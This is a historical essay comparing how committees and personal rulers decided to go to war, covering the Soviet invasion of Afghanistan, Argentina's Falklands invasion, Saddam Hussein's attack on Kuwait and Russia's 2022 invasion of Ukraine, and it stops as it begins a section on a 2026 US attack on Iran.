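On 9 August 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War met to discuss whether to stop fighting. Its six members were the prime minister, the foreign minister, the two service ministers and the two chiefs of staff. During the day they learned that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. All six wanted to preserve the throne. Three would surrender on that condition alone, while the other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and limit any occupation.

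The cabinet could not agree either. That night the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, took the unusual step of bringing the disagreement to the emperor, who sided with those willing to surrender. He sided with them again on 14 August, after the Allies had replied. He only had to choose between two groups in 1945, whereas to prevent the war in 1941 he would have had to overrule all his ministers, who had brought him a unanimous recommendation.

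A veto restrains a government only if its holders are willing to use it and can accept what happens when nobody acts. In November 1941, a deadlock would have left Japan at peace, but the embargo made peace look like slow defeat, and the men who could have refused to fight kept quiet. During the deadlock of August 1945, the war and the daily bombing continued.

Much of the evidence about the surrender comes from people who had reason to present themselves as peacemakers. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) relied mainly on interviews with surviving military, government and palace leaders. Its investigators could not question the foreign minister, whom the Allies were holding for trial, or the war minister, General Korechika Anami, who had killed himself.

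Anami had argued for the extra conditions and could still have brought down the cabinet by resigning, but he stayed and signed the surrender edict with the other ministers. That night, junior officers seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender broadcast. They failed to find it, but the attempt suggests that the emperor's fear of a coup in 1941 had some basis.

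## The Soviet Politburo in 1979 and Argentina's junta in 1982

Like Japan's leaders in 1941, two later ruling groups decided unanimously to go to war and suffered badly for it. The Soviet Politburo, the party committee that governed the country, decided in December 1979 to send troops into Afghanistan. Argentina's junta, made up of the commanders of the army, navy and air force, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Formally, both were committees. The Politburo was largely civilian and its members had removed a leader, Khrushchev, in 1964, while the junta was entirely military.

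### Three days in March 1979

In March 1979 a revolt broke out in Herat, in western Afghanistan. Part of the local army division joined it, and Afghanistan's communist leaders asked Moscow for troops. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979) covers the three days of argument that followed.

On 17 March most speakers leaned towards intervention. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan". Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, agreed, although he expected the world to call the Soviet Union an aggressor. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had two plans for sending in troops. Andrei Kirilenko, who chaired the meeting in Leonid Brezhnev's absence, asked whom the soldiers would fight if ordinary Afghans had joined the rebels.

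Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, then telephoned the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki. Taraki admitted that almost nobody supported his government. He wanted Soviet Tajiks in Afghan uniforms to drive the tanks, and Kosygin told him that the world would find out at once.

When the Politburo met again on 18 March, Andropov said that only Soviet "bayonets" could save the Afghan revolution and that using them was an unacceptable risk. Gromyko now agreed. He said that Soviet troops would have to shoot at the Afghan people, and that intervention would wreck détente, the arms talks and Brezhnev's planned meeting with President Carter. In return, he said, the Soviet Union would gain a poor country of little importance in world affairs. Konstantin Chernenko also expected accusations of aggression, according to the University of Maryland's *Excerpt from Politburo Meeting on Soviet Invasion of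 Afghanistan* (1979). On 19 March Brezhnev endorsed the decision to send weapons and advisers but no troops.

In March 1979 the Politburo's members learned something new and changed their minds within a day. This looks like a good example of what a committee can do, but they may also have been following Brezhnev. Ustinov mentioned on 19 March that he had consulted Brezhnev before speaking to an Afghan minister the previous morning, so some members could have known what their leader wanted before they argued for it.

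### Five men in December

That autumn Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, overthrew him and had him killed. The Soviet leaders distrusted Amin. *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (Andropov, Gromyko et al., 1979), their official justification, begins with the coup and the murder.

On 8 December Brezhnev, whose health was failing, met Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, in his private office. *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU Decision* describes the discussion. Andropov and Ustinov warned that the United States might put Pershing missiles in Afghanistan, that Pakistan or Iraq might use Afghan uranium for nuclear weapons, and that the CIA wanted to create a "new Great Ottoman Empire" that would take in the southern Soviet republics. The group asked for two plans to replace Amin with Babrak Karmal, one using KGB agents and the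 other sending in Soviet troops.

In March the Politburo had considered fighting a popular revolt. In December the five men were considering replacing a ruler, which must have seemed a smaller and shorter task. They also had less to lose by damaging détente. Brezhnev and Carter had already met and signed their arms treaty in June, the American Senate had not ratified it, and NATO was about to approve new missiles for Western Europe. But nothing had happened to make Afghans more willing to accept foreign troops, and their unwillingness had been the main objection in March.

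On 10 December Ustinov told the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov again objected, calling the plan "reckless" and saying that a force of that size could not stabilise Afghanistan. Ustinov replied, "Are you going to teach the Politburo?" Ogarkov then repeated his case to Brezhnev's inner group, adding that Afghans had never tolerated foreigners on their soil, but he failed to persuade them either.

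Vasily Zaplatin, a general who had been advising the Afghan army, told Ustinov that Soviet intelligence was exaggerating the danger. Ustinov showed him a telegram from the KGB's man in Kabul and said that the people there could not agree, but Moscow had to decide. In Jost's terms, the institutions were siloed. The KGB and the army each had a view of the Afghan forces, and nobody made them resolve their disagreement before the leaders acted on one view. However, Lyakhovskiy was a Soviet officer, and officers have reason to remember advising against a war that was lost.

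On 12 December a larger group ratified the plan. The University of Maryland's *CC CPSU Politburo Resolution # 176/125* (1979), a handwritten page about "the situation in 'A'", approves "measures" proposed by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko and puts the three men in charge of carrying them out. It does not mention troops. Eleven people attended the meeting, including Brezhnev. Kosygin, whom Lyakhovskiy describes as opposed, was absent. At least one signature dates from 26 December, the day after the troops crossed the border. The Wilson Center's *Summary of a CC CPSU Meeting* (1979) records that the three men reported on their progress on 26 December and Brezhnev approved their next steps.

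The circulation lists also became shorter. In March, eleven officials received a decision on aid and publicity measures for Afghanistan, according to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decisions on Afghanistan* (1979). The University of Maryland's *Extract from CPSU CC Politburo Decision* (1979) shows that on 6 December only Brezhnev, Andropov, Gromyko, Suslov and Ustinov received a decision to send a special detachment. A secret military order would have had fewer readers anyway, so the lists somewhat overstate how much the group making decisions shrank.

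Shrinking a committee can remove most of the protection it offers. Suppose that each of eleven members would wrongly approve an invasion with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that all must agree. They would approve it 2% of the time. If five of them decide in private and the other six sign whatever they receive, the chance of approval rises to 17%. If two of the five also defer to the three who wrote the proposal, it rises to 34%.

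Soviet special forces killed Amin on 27 December and installed Karmal. The war lasted until February 1989 and killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers. Estimates of Afghan deaths range from about half a million to well over a million. The United States shelved the arms treaty, as Gromyko had feared in March. The decision fits the definition of a catastrophic military error unusually well, because the men who made it had explained nine months earlier why it was a bad idea.

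### The same leaders and Poland

In August 1980 strikes in Poland led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon threatened communist rule. The Politburo set up a commission on Poland under Suslov. In *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981*, Kramer (1999) finds that Suslov, Andropov, Gromyko and Ustinov dominated the discussions. Politburo members based outside Moscow attended none of the fifteen sessions whose transcripts Kramer translated. The same four men had joined Brezhnev in his office in December 1979, but this time they did not invade.

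Soviet leaders considered using force in Poland. The commission drew up military preparations in its first days, according to Polish History's *December 1980 the Soviet invasion of Poland*. According to History Ireland's *Soviet invasion?*, Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA, warned in early December 1980 that fifteen Soviet divisions would enter Poland on the 8th, but they did not. At a meeting with his allies, the Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, assured them that his party could control the crisis by itself. On 11 December the Politburo endorsed the results of the meeting, according to a record at the University of Maryland.

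By the autumn of 1981 the Politburo was firmer in its refusal to send troops to Poland. The Bukovsky Archive's *Poland discussed in Soviet bloc* (2016) records Andropov and Ustinov both saying on 29 October that Soviet troops must not go. In the Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), from 10 December, Andropov accepted that Solidarity might take control of Poland and said the leaders' first concern must be the Soviet Union. He expected Western sanctions. Suslov said sending troops would mean "a catastrophe". Three days later the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law with Polish forces.

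| | Afghanistan, March 1979 | Afghanistan, December 1979 | Poland, 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Many Politburo members, over three days | Brezhnev and four colleagues, then a larger group that ratified their plan | The same four, a commission of nine and later ten, and repeated Politburo sessions |
| Information | Telephone calls to Afghan leaders, reports from advisers | KGB reports that an army adviser disputed | Reports from envoys and, from March 1981, a joint working group of party, KGB, military and foreign ministry officials |
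| Expected cost | War against the population, end of détente | A temporary operation | Sanctions, lost prestige, catastrophe in Poland |
| Alternative to Soviet troops | Weapons and advisers | A KGB operation against Amin | Martial law under Jaruzelski |
| Outcome | No troops | Invasion | No troops |

The expected consequences of intervening and the availability of an alternative probably mattered most. Poland's own army could do what Soviet leaders wanted, while in Afghanistan the man in charge of the army was the one they wanted to remove. Sayle, a historian who compared Andropov's advice in several crises, concludes that Andropov looked for an internal solution before recommending force. That fits his behaviour in both countries, and in Poland such a solution was available.

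The Soviet leaders had also learned from Afghanistan. When they faced Solidarity, the men most responsible for that intervention could already see its disastrous results (Mastny, 1998, *The Soviet Non-Invasion of Poland in 1980/81*). Other leaders had not drawn the same lesson. Erich Honecker of East Germany pressed for arrests even if they led to bloodshed, and Gustáv Husák of Czechoslovakia thought Poland needed the treatment his country had received in 1968.

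It is less certain what Moscow would have done if martial law had failed. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, later claimed that the Soviet Union never intended to intervene. Jaruzelski said he had been trying to keep Soviet troops out, but according to *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982*, notes kept by Kulikov's aide suggest he was counting on them as a reserve. The minutes of 10 December are better evidence of what the Politburo wanted, because its members spoke in secret and disowned any promise Kulikov might have made.

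### Three commanders and a secret plan

Argentina's junta in early 1982 consisted of Admiral Jorge Anaya, Brigadier General Basilio Lami Dozo of the air force, and General Leopoldo Galtieri, who was also president. Argentina claims the Falklands, which it calls the Malvinas, and talks with Britain over the islands had made little progress.

Many histories describe a bargain in which Anaya supported Galtieri's takeover of the presidency in December 1981 and Galtieri let the navy pursue its plan for the islands. *Necesidad política, decisión militar*, an opinion article in La Nación, gives some support for this account. It reports that Anaya told another admiral that the regime had deteriorated and needed something to unite society, and that the Malvinas were the answer. Lami Dozo later concluded that Anaya and Galtieri had been discussing the islands since April 1981.

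Six retired officers, two from each service, conducted the official inquiry under Lieutenant General Benjamín Rattenbach. Their findings, known as the Rattenbach report, appear in the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales' *Informe Final de la Comisión de Análisis y Evaluación de las responsabilidades* (2007). According to the report, in mid-December 1981 Anaya ordered his new operations chief, Vice Admiral Juan José Lombardo, to study how to take the islands and to tell only the navy's senior admirals. The army and air force did not learn of the idea until 5 January. This timing is consistent with a bargain but does not prove one. If there was a bargain, it resembled the logrolling between Japan's services, with one side getting the presidency.

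On 12 January the junta gave the planning to three officers, one from each service, and ordered complete secrecy. They worked almost without assistants and wrote their papers by hand. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Malvinas Special Commission files* (2022) include 47 pages that the junta considered on 26 March, when it decided to invade. Each planner first presented the work to his own commander, so the junta did not examine the first draft together.

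Rattenbach and his colleagues thought a contingency plan did not need such secrecy unless the junta had all but decided to invade. The secrecy also cut the planners off from people who could have corrected them. In 1981 the government's planning secretariat had helped prepare an intelligence plan that treated war with Britain as a serious short-term possibility and ranked it second among the country's external conflicts. Neither the junta, the cabinet nor the three planners knew this document existed.

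### Who knew that Britain might fight

The planners had first expected to invade no earlier than July, then moved the earliest date to 15 May. On 19 March, Argentine scrap workers landed on South Georgia, another British-held island, without the permits Britain required. Britain protested, and the junta feared that Britain would reinforce the Falklands. A week after the landing, the junta set the invasion for the first days of April.

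The junta planned to occupy the islands without bloodshed, withdraw most of the troops within five days and negotiate from a stronger position. According to the Rattenbach report, the commanders falsely assumed that Britain would respond with diplomacy or at most a show of force, and that the United States would prevent a war between two of its friends. Anaya testified that the government had expected the United States to be grateful for Argentina's military help in Central America. The report shows that much contrary information was available.

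| What someone in the government knew | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Britain planned to retire much of its surface fleet from May 1982, so waiting would help Argentina | The press covered it widely, but the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, never asked the ambassador in London about it |
| Britain might respond with force | The three planners warned of this in writing but did not stress it when the junta met on 26 March |
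| Argentina needed a plan to defend the islands | The Joint Staff received the task on 16 March and had not finished when the junta ordered the invasion |
| The United States would support Britain in a war | The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's ambassador on 1 April, and the message reached Galtieri and Lami Dozo that day |

The clearest warning came last, too late to change a plan already under way. President Reagan also telephoned Galtieri that night and offered to help avoid a war. Argentine forces landed on 2 April. Argentina did not issue its plan for defending the islands until 12 April, when a British fleet was already at sea.

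The plan was to withdraw the troops after the landing and negotiate, and Galtieri could still have done so. But enthusiastic crowds filled the streets, and he made public promises that left him little room to compromise. The junta began sending reinforcements on 3 April. Once the troops had landed, a commander could have used his veto only to block a withdrawal.

The defeated commanders had a reason to exaggerate their surprise at Britain's response. *2 de Abril de 1982*, a study of the intelligence behind the war, observes that Argentina's rulers later used that surprise as their main explanation for surrendering. It also describes a school of historians who think the junta went to war for domestic political reasons. If they are right, better forecasts would have helped only by showing the junta that a war meant to save the regime would probably destroy it.

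### Defeat and punishment

British forces recaptured the islands on 14 June. An early count in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, gives 712 Argentine and 255 British deaths; later figures put the Argentine dead at 649. All three commanders lost their posts. Military rule collapsed, and Argentines elected a civilian government in 1983. A military court convicted the three men in 1986 of mishandling the war, and President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1989. Weeks found that juntas punish their leaders for defeat, but the risk of punishment had not made these three careful.

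The inquiry is exceptional evidence because its members could demand documents and question generals within a year of the war. But in an interview in Pigna's *Informe Rattenbach* (2005), Rattenbach's son Augusto said that members tried to make their own service look good and the others look bad. He added that his father later found altered pages on the navy's conduct, though he could not prove it. According to MercoPress' *Argentina declassifies scathing review of blunders committed during Malvinas war* (2012), the last military ruler ordered the report kept secret for fifty years. The rivalry between members makes the report's criticism of all three commanders more believable, since every service had a representative who could have objected.

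### Had the committees become cliques?

A defender of collective decisions could argue that neither case was a fair test, because a clique had replaced the committee. The records on Afghanistan support this argument as far as procedure is concerned. Five men settled the main question in private, an opponent was absent from the meeting that ratified it, and the others signed a page that did not mention an invasion. Lyakhovskiy writes that every member knew how the general secretary would react to disagreement, so the right to refuse existed mainly in theory.

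But the group's small size does not explain its choice. Andropov, Gromyko and Ustinov had opposed sending troops by the end of the March debate, and they and Suslov later decided against sending troops to Poland. The same people reached different conclusions as the problem and their information changed. A wider debate in December might have forced them to answer their own earlier arguments, but Kirilenko, who had raised the best question in March, signed the resolution too.

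Excluding such cases would also bias the comparison in favor of committees. If groups that formally share power tend to hand it to a few members in a crisis, the resulting errors should count as committee errors.

The excuse fits Argentina poorly, because the junta had only three members to begin with and all three approved the invasion. Only their circle of advisers shrank. Anaya had a head start of some weeks, and Galtieri may have owed him a favour, so their judgements were not independent. But the invasion was still a committee decision, and the committee failed mainly because its members had shut out the officials who knew most.

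### Did soldiers share the same mistakes?

The other explanation, which follows Weeks's account of juntas, is that officers who share a faith in force are poor at checking one another. In Argentina all three commanders accepted the same two assumptions about Britain and the United States, and another general or two might well have accepted them too.

Even the inquiry's members shared some of the junta's outlook, and were more critical of how and when it used force than of the idea of using it. Rattenbach and his colleagues called the invasion unfeasible as planned, and said that Argentina could never have defended the islands against Britain's full strength. Yet they thought it reasonable to study a military option, and suggested that it would have been more sensible to settle the South Georgia dispute, win diplomatic support and leave the occupation for a later date.

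But civilians made the same mistakes. Costa Méndez, a lawyer, misjudged the American position and failed to consult his own ambassador. The inquiry also blames secrecy and haste for much of the faulty planning, and both would have damaged a civilian cabinet's plans too. With a few more weeks, the Joint Staff's officers might have told the junta that it could not hold the islands.

In Moscow, the professional soldiers Ogarkov and Zaplatin objected to the Afghan plan but lost to a group of party officials, a diplomat, the head of the secret police and a defence minister who had made his career in the arms industry. Shared military training therefore helps to explain the junta's error but not the Politburo's. In both capitals, the people best placed to judge the operation had no vote on it.

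## Saddam Hussein in 1990 and Vladimir Putin in 2022

The Soviet Politburo and Argentina's junta went to war although several men formally had to agree. Saddam Hussein could decide alone to invade Kuwait in August 1990, and so could Vladimir Putin when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Both held meetings beforehand, but nobody else who attended could block the decision.

The evidence about Iraq is much better than the evidence about Russia. In 2003 American forces captured several thousand hours of recordings of Saddam's meetings, and *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts from 87 of the recordings. The collection has gaps, and Saddam seems to have discussed some of his most sensitive business with one adviser at a time, without recording the conversations. Nothing similar has come out of Moscow, so accounts of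 Putin's decision depend heavily on what unnamed officials told journalists.

### The attack on Iran

Saddam became president in July 1979 and immediately purged the ruling Baath Party. Guards led dozens of senior members out of a conference hall, and the regime executed many of them. Fourteen months later he attacked Iran, whose army had lost many of its officers since the revolution. Iraqi military intelligence had reported that Iran could neither launch a wide offensive nor "defend on a large scale".

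On 16 September 1980, six days before the invasion of Iran, Saddam told senior officials that he meant to take full control of the Shatt al-Arab, a border river that Iraq had agreed in 1975 to share with Iran. A recording of the meeting shows that officials could raise practical worries. One feared that a long war would drain Iraq's resources. Another warned that the plan might lead to full-scale war, that Iran had the better navy, and that the Soviet Union would not keep supplying ammunition for long. Neither man opposed the plan, and a third official called it "a historical chance". Saddam expected to hurt Iran until it accepted his terms.

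Within a week of invading Iran, Saddam accepted a UN call for a ceasefire, but Iran refused. The war lasted eight years, caused nearly a million casualties on both sides combined, and left Iraq about $80 billion in debt.

Saddam survived this failure because he had killed or frightened the people who might have replaced him. According to a widely told story, his health minister suggested in 1982 that he step aside until peace returned, and Saddam had the man killed. Iraq's victories in the last months of the war also let him present the ceasefire as a triumph. He told his officers in the summer of 1988 that the war's end was "better than we had hoped".

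### From two islands to the whole of Kuwait

Iraq's oil revenue in 1989 was about half what it had been before the war with Iran. Kuwait was pumping more than its agreed quota, which lowered the price of oil. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait's emir to cancel $8 billion of debt and give it another $10 billion, and he refused.

Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, traces the decision through Iraqi, American and British records. On 27 June Saddam told his closest advisers that the Kuwaitis did not understand words and that Iraq would have to use "another language". The government drew up one plan to seize two islands and a border strip up to 50 kilometres deep, and another to take the whole country. Chardell finds that Saddam favoured the smaller plan until late July, when he concluded that holding all of Kuwait would help him deter the United States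 and Israel. Preparations for the larger plan had probably begun earlier, since the Iraqi air force photographed military targets in Kuwait City on 11 July. Woods (2008) reproduces the annotated photograph in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma’arik (The Mother of All Battles)*.

Several colleagues knew by then that Saddam might use force. In mid-July he and party leaders discussed a letter of complaint to the Arab League. One official suggested seizing Kuwait's oil wells by surprise and negotiating afterwards. Another, Taha Ma'ruf, objected mainly to the timing of an attack. He said the world would regard Iraq as the aggressor, and he wanted to explain Iraq's case first.

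The last talks with Kuwait failed on 1 August. Just before midnight, Saddam, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz and a few others decided to remove Kuwait's ruling family, and troops crossed the border within hours. Amatzia Baram, a historian of Iraq, says in a Washington Institute summary that Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before it began.

In another version, Saddam consulted only his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. After Kamil defected in 1995, the regime released a recording in which he seemed to call for the invasion. Kamil replied that Iraqi television had doctored it. Whoever Saddam consulted, Iraq had by then moved tens of thousands of troops to the border, and his colleagues had little time to argue even if they wanted to.

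Five days after the invasion, Saddam held a vote among his colleagues on what Kuwait's relationship with Iraq should be, and told the first man to answer in one word. Some wanted self-rule for Kuwait, and Aziz wanted to put off full unity for at least a year. Saddam then ordered Kuwait's new puppet government to send a letter so that Iraq could proclaim a full union the next day. He learned from the vote what his colleagues thought, or what they thought it was safe to say, but it did not bind him.

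### What Saddam expected of the United States

On 25 July Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, who told him that the United States took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. Critics later accused her of giving him a "green light". Chardell points out that Iraqi diplomats had heard the same statement from American officials at least three times in the week before, so Baghdad already knew the American position.

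Chardell argues that Saddam expected the United States to be hostile whatever he did. Since late 1989 he had believed that Soviet decline would leave America dominant for about five years, and that America and Israel would use those years to break Iraq. He thought Kuwait was overproducing oil as part of that plot. Some of the evidence comes from memoirs and from remarks Saddam made after the invasion, when a foreign plot was a useful excuse. But he had said much the same in public in February 1990, and Israeli military intelligence concluded that he meant it.

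If Chardell is right, Saddam's worst mistake was underestimating American strength. On 7 August he told colleagues that "all they can do is bring their airplanes and start bombing", and challenged them to name a case in which an aeroplane had settled anything. In January 1991 a coalition of 33 countries began more than five weeks of air attacks, after which its ground forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours.

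Saddam had also persuaded himself that doing nothing would be fatal. Aziz later described the choice as striking first or being "gradually" eaten up, which closely resembles Tojo's fear of gradual impoverishment in 1941. Iraq's finances were certainly bad. But the belief that an Israeli attack was imminent, which made the matter seem urgent, rested on weak reports. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a senior intelligence officer, later wrote that he had doubted them and thought they came from the Palestine Liberation Organization. His own service nevertheless issued a detailed warning of an Israeli strike in May. An Iraqi agency that dismissed the threat would have been contradicting Saddam's speeches. Whether Israel was planning a strike remains unclear, but the American government was warning it not to attack.

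### What officials kept from Saddam

Saddam knew that people hid bad news from him. In July 1984 he complained to air force officers that his commanders sometimes kept setbacks quiet until noon. He said he wanted the truth, "even the painful one", and that he visited the front and questioned ordinary soldiers to get it. He could learn on these visits whether a unit was short of men or morale, but Iraqi soldiers could not tell him what the American air force would do.

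Saddam also lacked the knowledge to catch some errors. In late 1983 or early 1984, an adviser told him that a tank of 1950s Soviet design was in the same class as an improved American M60. Woods and colleagues call this gross misinformation and note that Saddam does not seem to have known the difference.

The clearest admission came in the spring of 1991, after the defeat, when Hussein Kamil told Saddam that morale in Kuwait had sunk as low as it could go, and that the commanders had noticed but could not discuss it with him. Saddam asked whether they had been afraid or shy, and Kamil said both. Kamil also repeated a provincial governor's explanation that officials lied because all the others exaggerated, so a governor who told the truth would look as if he had done nothing and might lose his job. Saddam recalled that even at the worst moments his commanders had told him only "It will get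 better, God willing."

In interviews after 2003, Iraqi officers described a system in which each rank lied to the one above. They mostly dated the worst of the lying to the mid-1990s, so the recordings from 1984 and 1991 are better evidence about the invasion of Kuwait.

### Moscow, February 2022

Putin had access to warnings too. CIA director William Burns travelled to Moscow in November 2021 to tell the Russian leadership that an invasion would have severe consequences. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on Russia's General Staff, argued in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would fight, a quick victory was impossible and the West would send weapons.

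On 21 February 2022, Russian television showed Putin meeting his Security Council. He began by calling Ukraine's 2014 change of government an armed coup (Kremlin transcript, 2022). He then asked the members whether Russia should recognise two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine as independent states. All of them spoke in favour, although some wanted to give the West one last chance to make Ukraine concede, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian Security Council asks Putin to recognize occupied territories of eastern Ukraine* (2022).

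Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, was one of the more hesitant. When he stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly. Trying to agree with Putin, Naryshkin then said he supported making the territories part of Russia, but Putin replied that they were not discussing that.

Nobody at the televised session asked the council whether to invade the rest of Ukraine. CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2022) reported that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had confirmed he would meet the American secretary of state in Geneva on 24 February. Russia invaded that day. Lavrov may not have known about the plan, or he may have been helping to hide it. On 22 February the upper house of parliament unanimously gave the consent that the constitution requires before troops go abroad.

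What happened in private is much less certain. The Financial Times reported in 2023, citing unnamed sources, that only a handful of officials knew of the plan and that Lavrov learned of it a few hours before the attack. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that the FSB, Russia's security service, had told the Kremlin to expect little resistance, although polls the FSB had commissioned suggested that many Ukrainians would fight. The Post's account came largely from Ukrainian and Western officials, who had an interest in making Russian intelligence look foolish. In March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, but it did not release the intelligence behind the claim.

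### A war planned to last ten days

Russia's actions are the best evidence that Putin expected to win quickly. On the first day, airborne troops landed at Hostomel, an airport just outside Kyiv, while armoured columns drove towards the capital from Belarus. On 26 February, the state news agency RIA Novosti briefly published an article that prematurely celebrated a Russian victory.

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, used data from Ukraine's general staff to conclude that Russia meant to defeat Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. They found that senior officers in Moscow learned of the plan only days in advance and that many units received their orders within hours of crossing the border. As in Argentina in 1982, secrecy kept the plan from people who could have found its faults. Ukraine did not collapse, and by early April Russian forces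 had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

The war then went on for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that by the end of 2025 Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 dead, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000 military casualties, including up to 140,000 dead. The United Nations had confirmed about 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine and believed the true number was higher. These figures do not include losses in 2026.

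At the end of 2025 Russia held roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including the 7% or so that it or its proxies had controlled before the invasion. Finland and Sweden had joined NATO, whose growth Putin had wanted to stop. The invasion is less clearly a catastrophic error than Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, where he lost everything he had seized, because Russia gained land that Putin may value more than the lives lost taking it. But it was a disaster compared with the plan to control the whole country within days.

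### How fear distorts a ruler's judgement

When a ruler can punish anyone, some things become unsafe to tell him. In Iraq, an official who told Saddam the wrong thing could be killed. In Russia before the 2022 invasion, he was more likely to lose his job or property, or to be humiliated on television, as Naryshkin was. Most officials don't need to lie outright, since they can soften or delay a report. Suppose news of an unprepared army has to pass through four levels of command. Even if each level passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the ruler intact only 41% of the time.

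The ruler receives reports that agree with one another and with him, so he becomes more confident. He may suspect flattery, as Saddam did, but he can't tell which reports are false. If he threatens to punish liars, he may only give his officials another reason to be afraid.

A personalist ruler may not learn from defeat. Weeks found that such rulers usually stay in office after losing a war, and a ruler who stays in office can impose his own account of it. Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard commander, recalled telling a military conference in December 1995 that Iraq could no longer fight the Americans with heavy forces and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam answered that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the room would all be dead, and that since they were alive, Iraq had won in 1991. By Hamdani's account, the air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end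 of 1996, but changed the report to say that it would grow stronger.

A ruler who stays in power after a failed war can also start another. When colleagues rarely remove leaders who lose wars, more of those leaders are left who could repeat the mistake. Saddam survived his failed war with Iran, invaded Kuwait in 1990, and stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003 removed him.

Putin's case fits this last part less well. His earlier uses of force, against Georgia in 2008 and in Crimea in 2014, had succeeded with little loss, so his overconfidence in 2022 came more from success than from a failure he had not learned from. His security in office matters more for explaining why he kept fighting. He survived the retreat from Kyiv and a mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in June 2023, and won an election in 2024 without a serious opponent.

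Advisers' fear is only part of the explanation, since Saddam and Putin both heard or could have read accurate warnings. But it distinguishes them from a president such as Kennedy, whose advisers also lacked a veto but did not risk prison or death by arguing with him. Under personal rule, the leader's power keeps colleagues from stopping a bad decision and also makes them less willing to tell him it is bad.

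### Would a council have refused?

Many of Putin's officials shared his aims. At the televised meeting, Lavrov complained that the West would not accept Russia's main demands, above all an end to NATO's eastward expansion, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to questions at Security Council* (2022). Russia might have invaded even if these officials had held real votes.

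Officials' agreement in front of a ruler who can end their careers is poor evidence of how they would vote if they were free to choose. They could also share Putin's aim without supporting a march on Kyiv to achieve it. Reuters reported in September 2022, citing three unnamed people close to the Russian leadership, that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak told him around the start of the war that Kozak had a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Putin reportedly said it was not enough. The Kremlin denied the story. If the story is true, at least one senior official thought Russia could get what it had publicly demanded without conquering Ukraine.

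In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, Kertzer said that Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion was going worse than he had expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking. Putin did take bigger risks in September 2022, when he called up about 300,000 reservists and announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions. But nobody can know what a council would have done in his place.

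Kertzer was talking mainly about gambling after a setback. Much of what went wrong before the invasion came from poor information and fear, which his experiments did not test, so they do not show that a council with better information and the power to refuse would have approved the same plan.

The doubts about a council are stronger for Iraq. The recordings show colleagues who believed in the American and Zionist plot as firmly as Saddam did, and one who wanted to seize the oil wells before Saddam had agreed to it. With a veto, the more cautious among them might have held out for the smaller plan, but that was still a plan to attack Kuwait. However, these were the men left after Saddam's purge of 1979, so giving them votes would have created a council he had selected. A system in which he could not have carried out the purge would probably have produced different men.

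### Personal rulers who stayed out of major wars

Rulers with unchecked power can still stay out of major wars. Francisco Franco, whom no colleague in Spain could overrule, met Hitler in October 1940 but stayed out of the Second World War, apart from sending volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. Saparmurat Niyazov, who had similar power in Turkmenistan, declared his country permanently neutral and fought no wars. A poor country, an exhausted army or simple caution can be enough to keep such a ruler out of a major war.

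Such cases don't show that personal rule is safe, however. Suppose that an unchecked ruler has a 1% chance each year of starting a disastrous war, and a leader with colleagues who can stop him has a 0.5% chance. Over twenty years, 82% of the unchecked rulers would avoid disaster, compared with 90% of the others, even though personal rule doubled the annual risk. By the same reasoning, the disasters of Saddam and Putin can't establish that personal rule increases the risk, because that requires data on many rulers, such as Weeks's.

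A leader whom nobody can refuse can abandon a war aim as easily as he adopted it. Less than two weeks after invading Kuwait, Saddam offered Iran a return to the 1975 treaty to free the troops guarding his eastern border. He thereby gave up the claim to the Shatt al-Arab, for which Iraq had fought for eight years. A cabinet whose members had vetoes might have argued over that concession for months.

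## The American decision to attack Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump gave the American order alone, as Saddam and Putin had given theirs, but several of his advisers had told him their doubts beforehand without risking prison. The case helps show what frank warnings achieve when advisers cannot block the decision.

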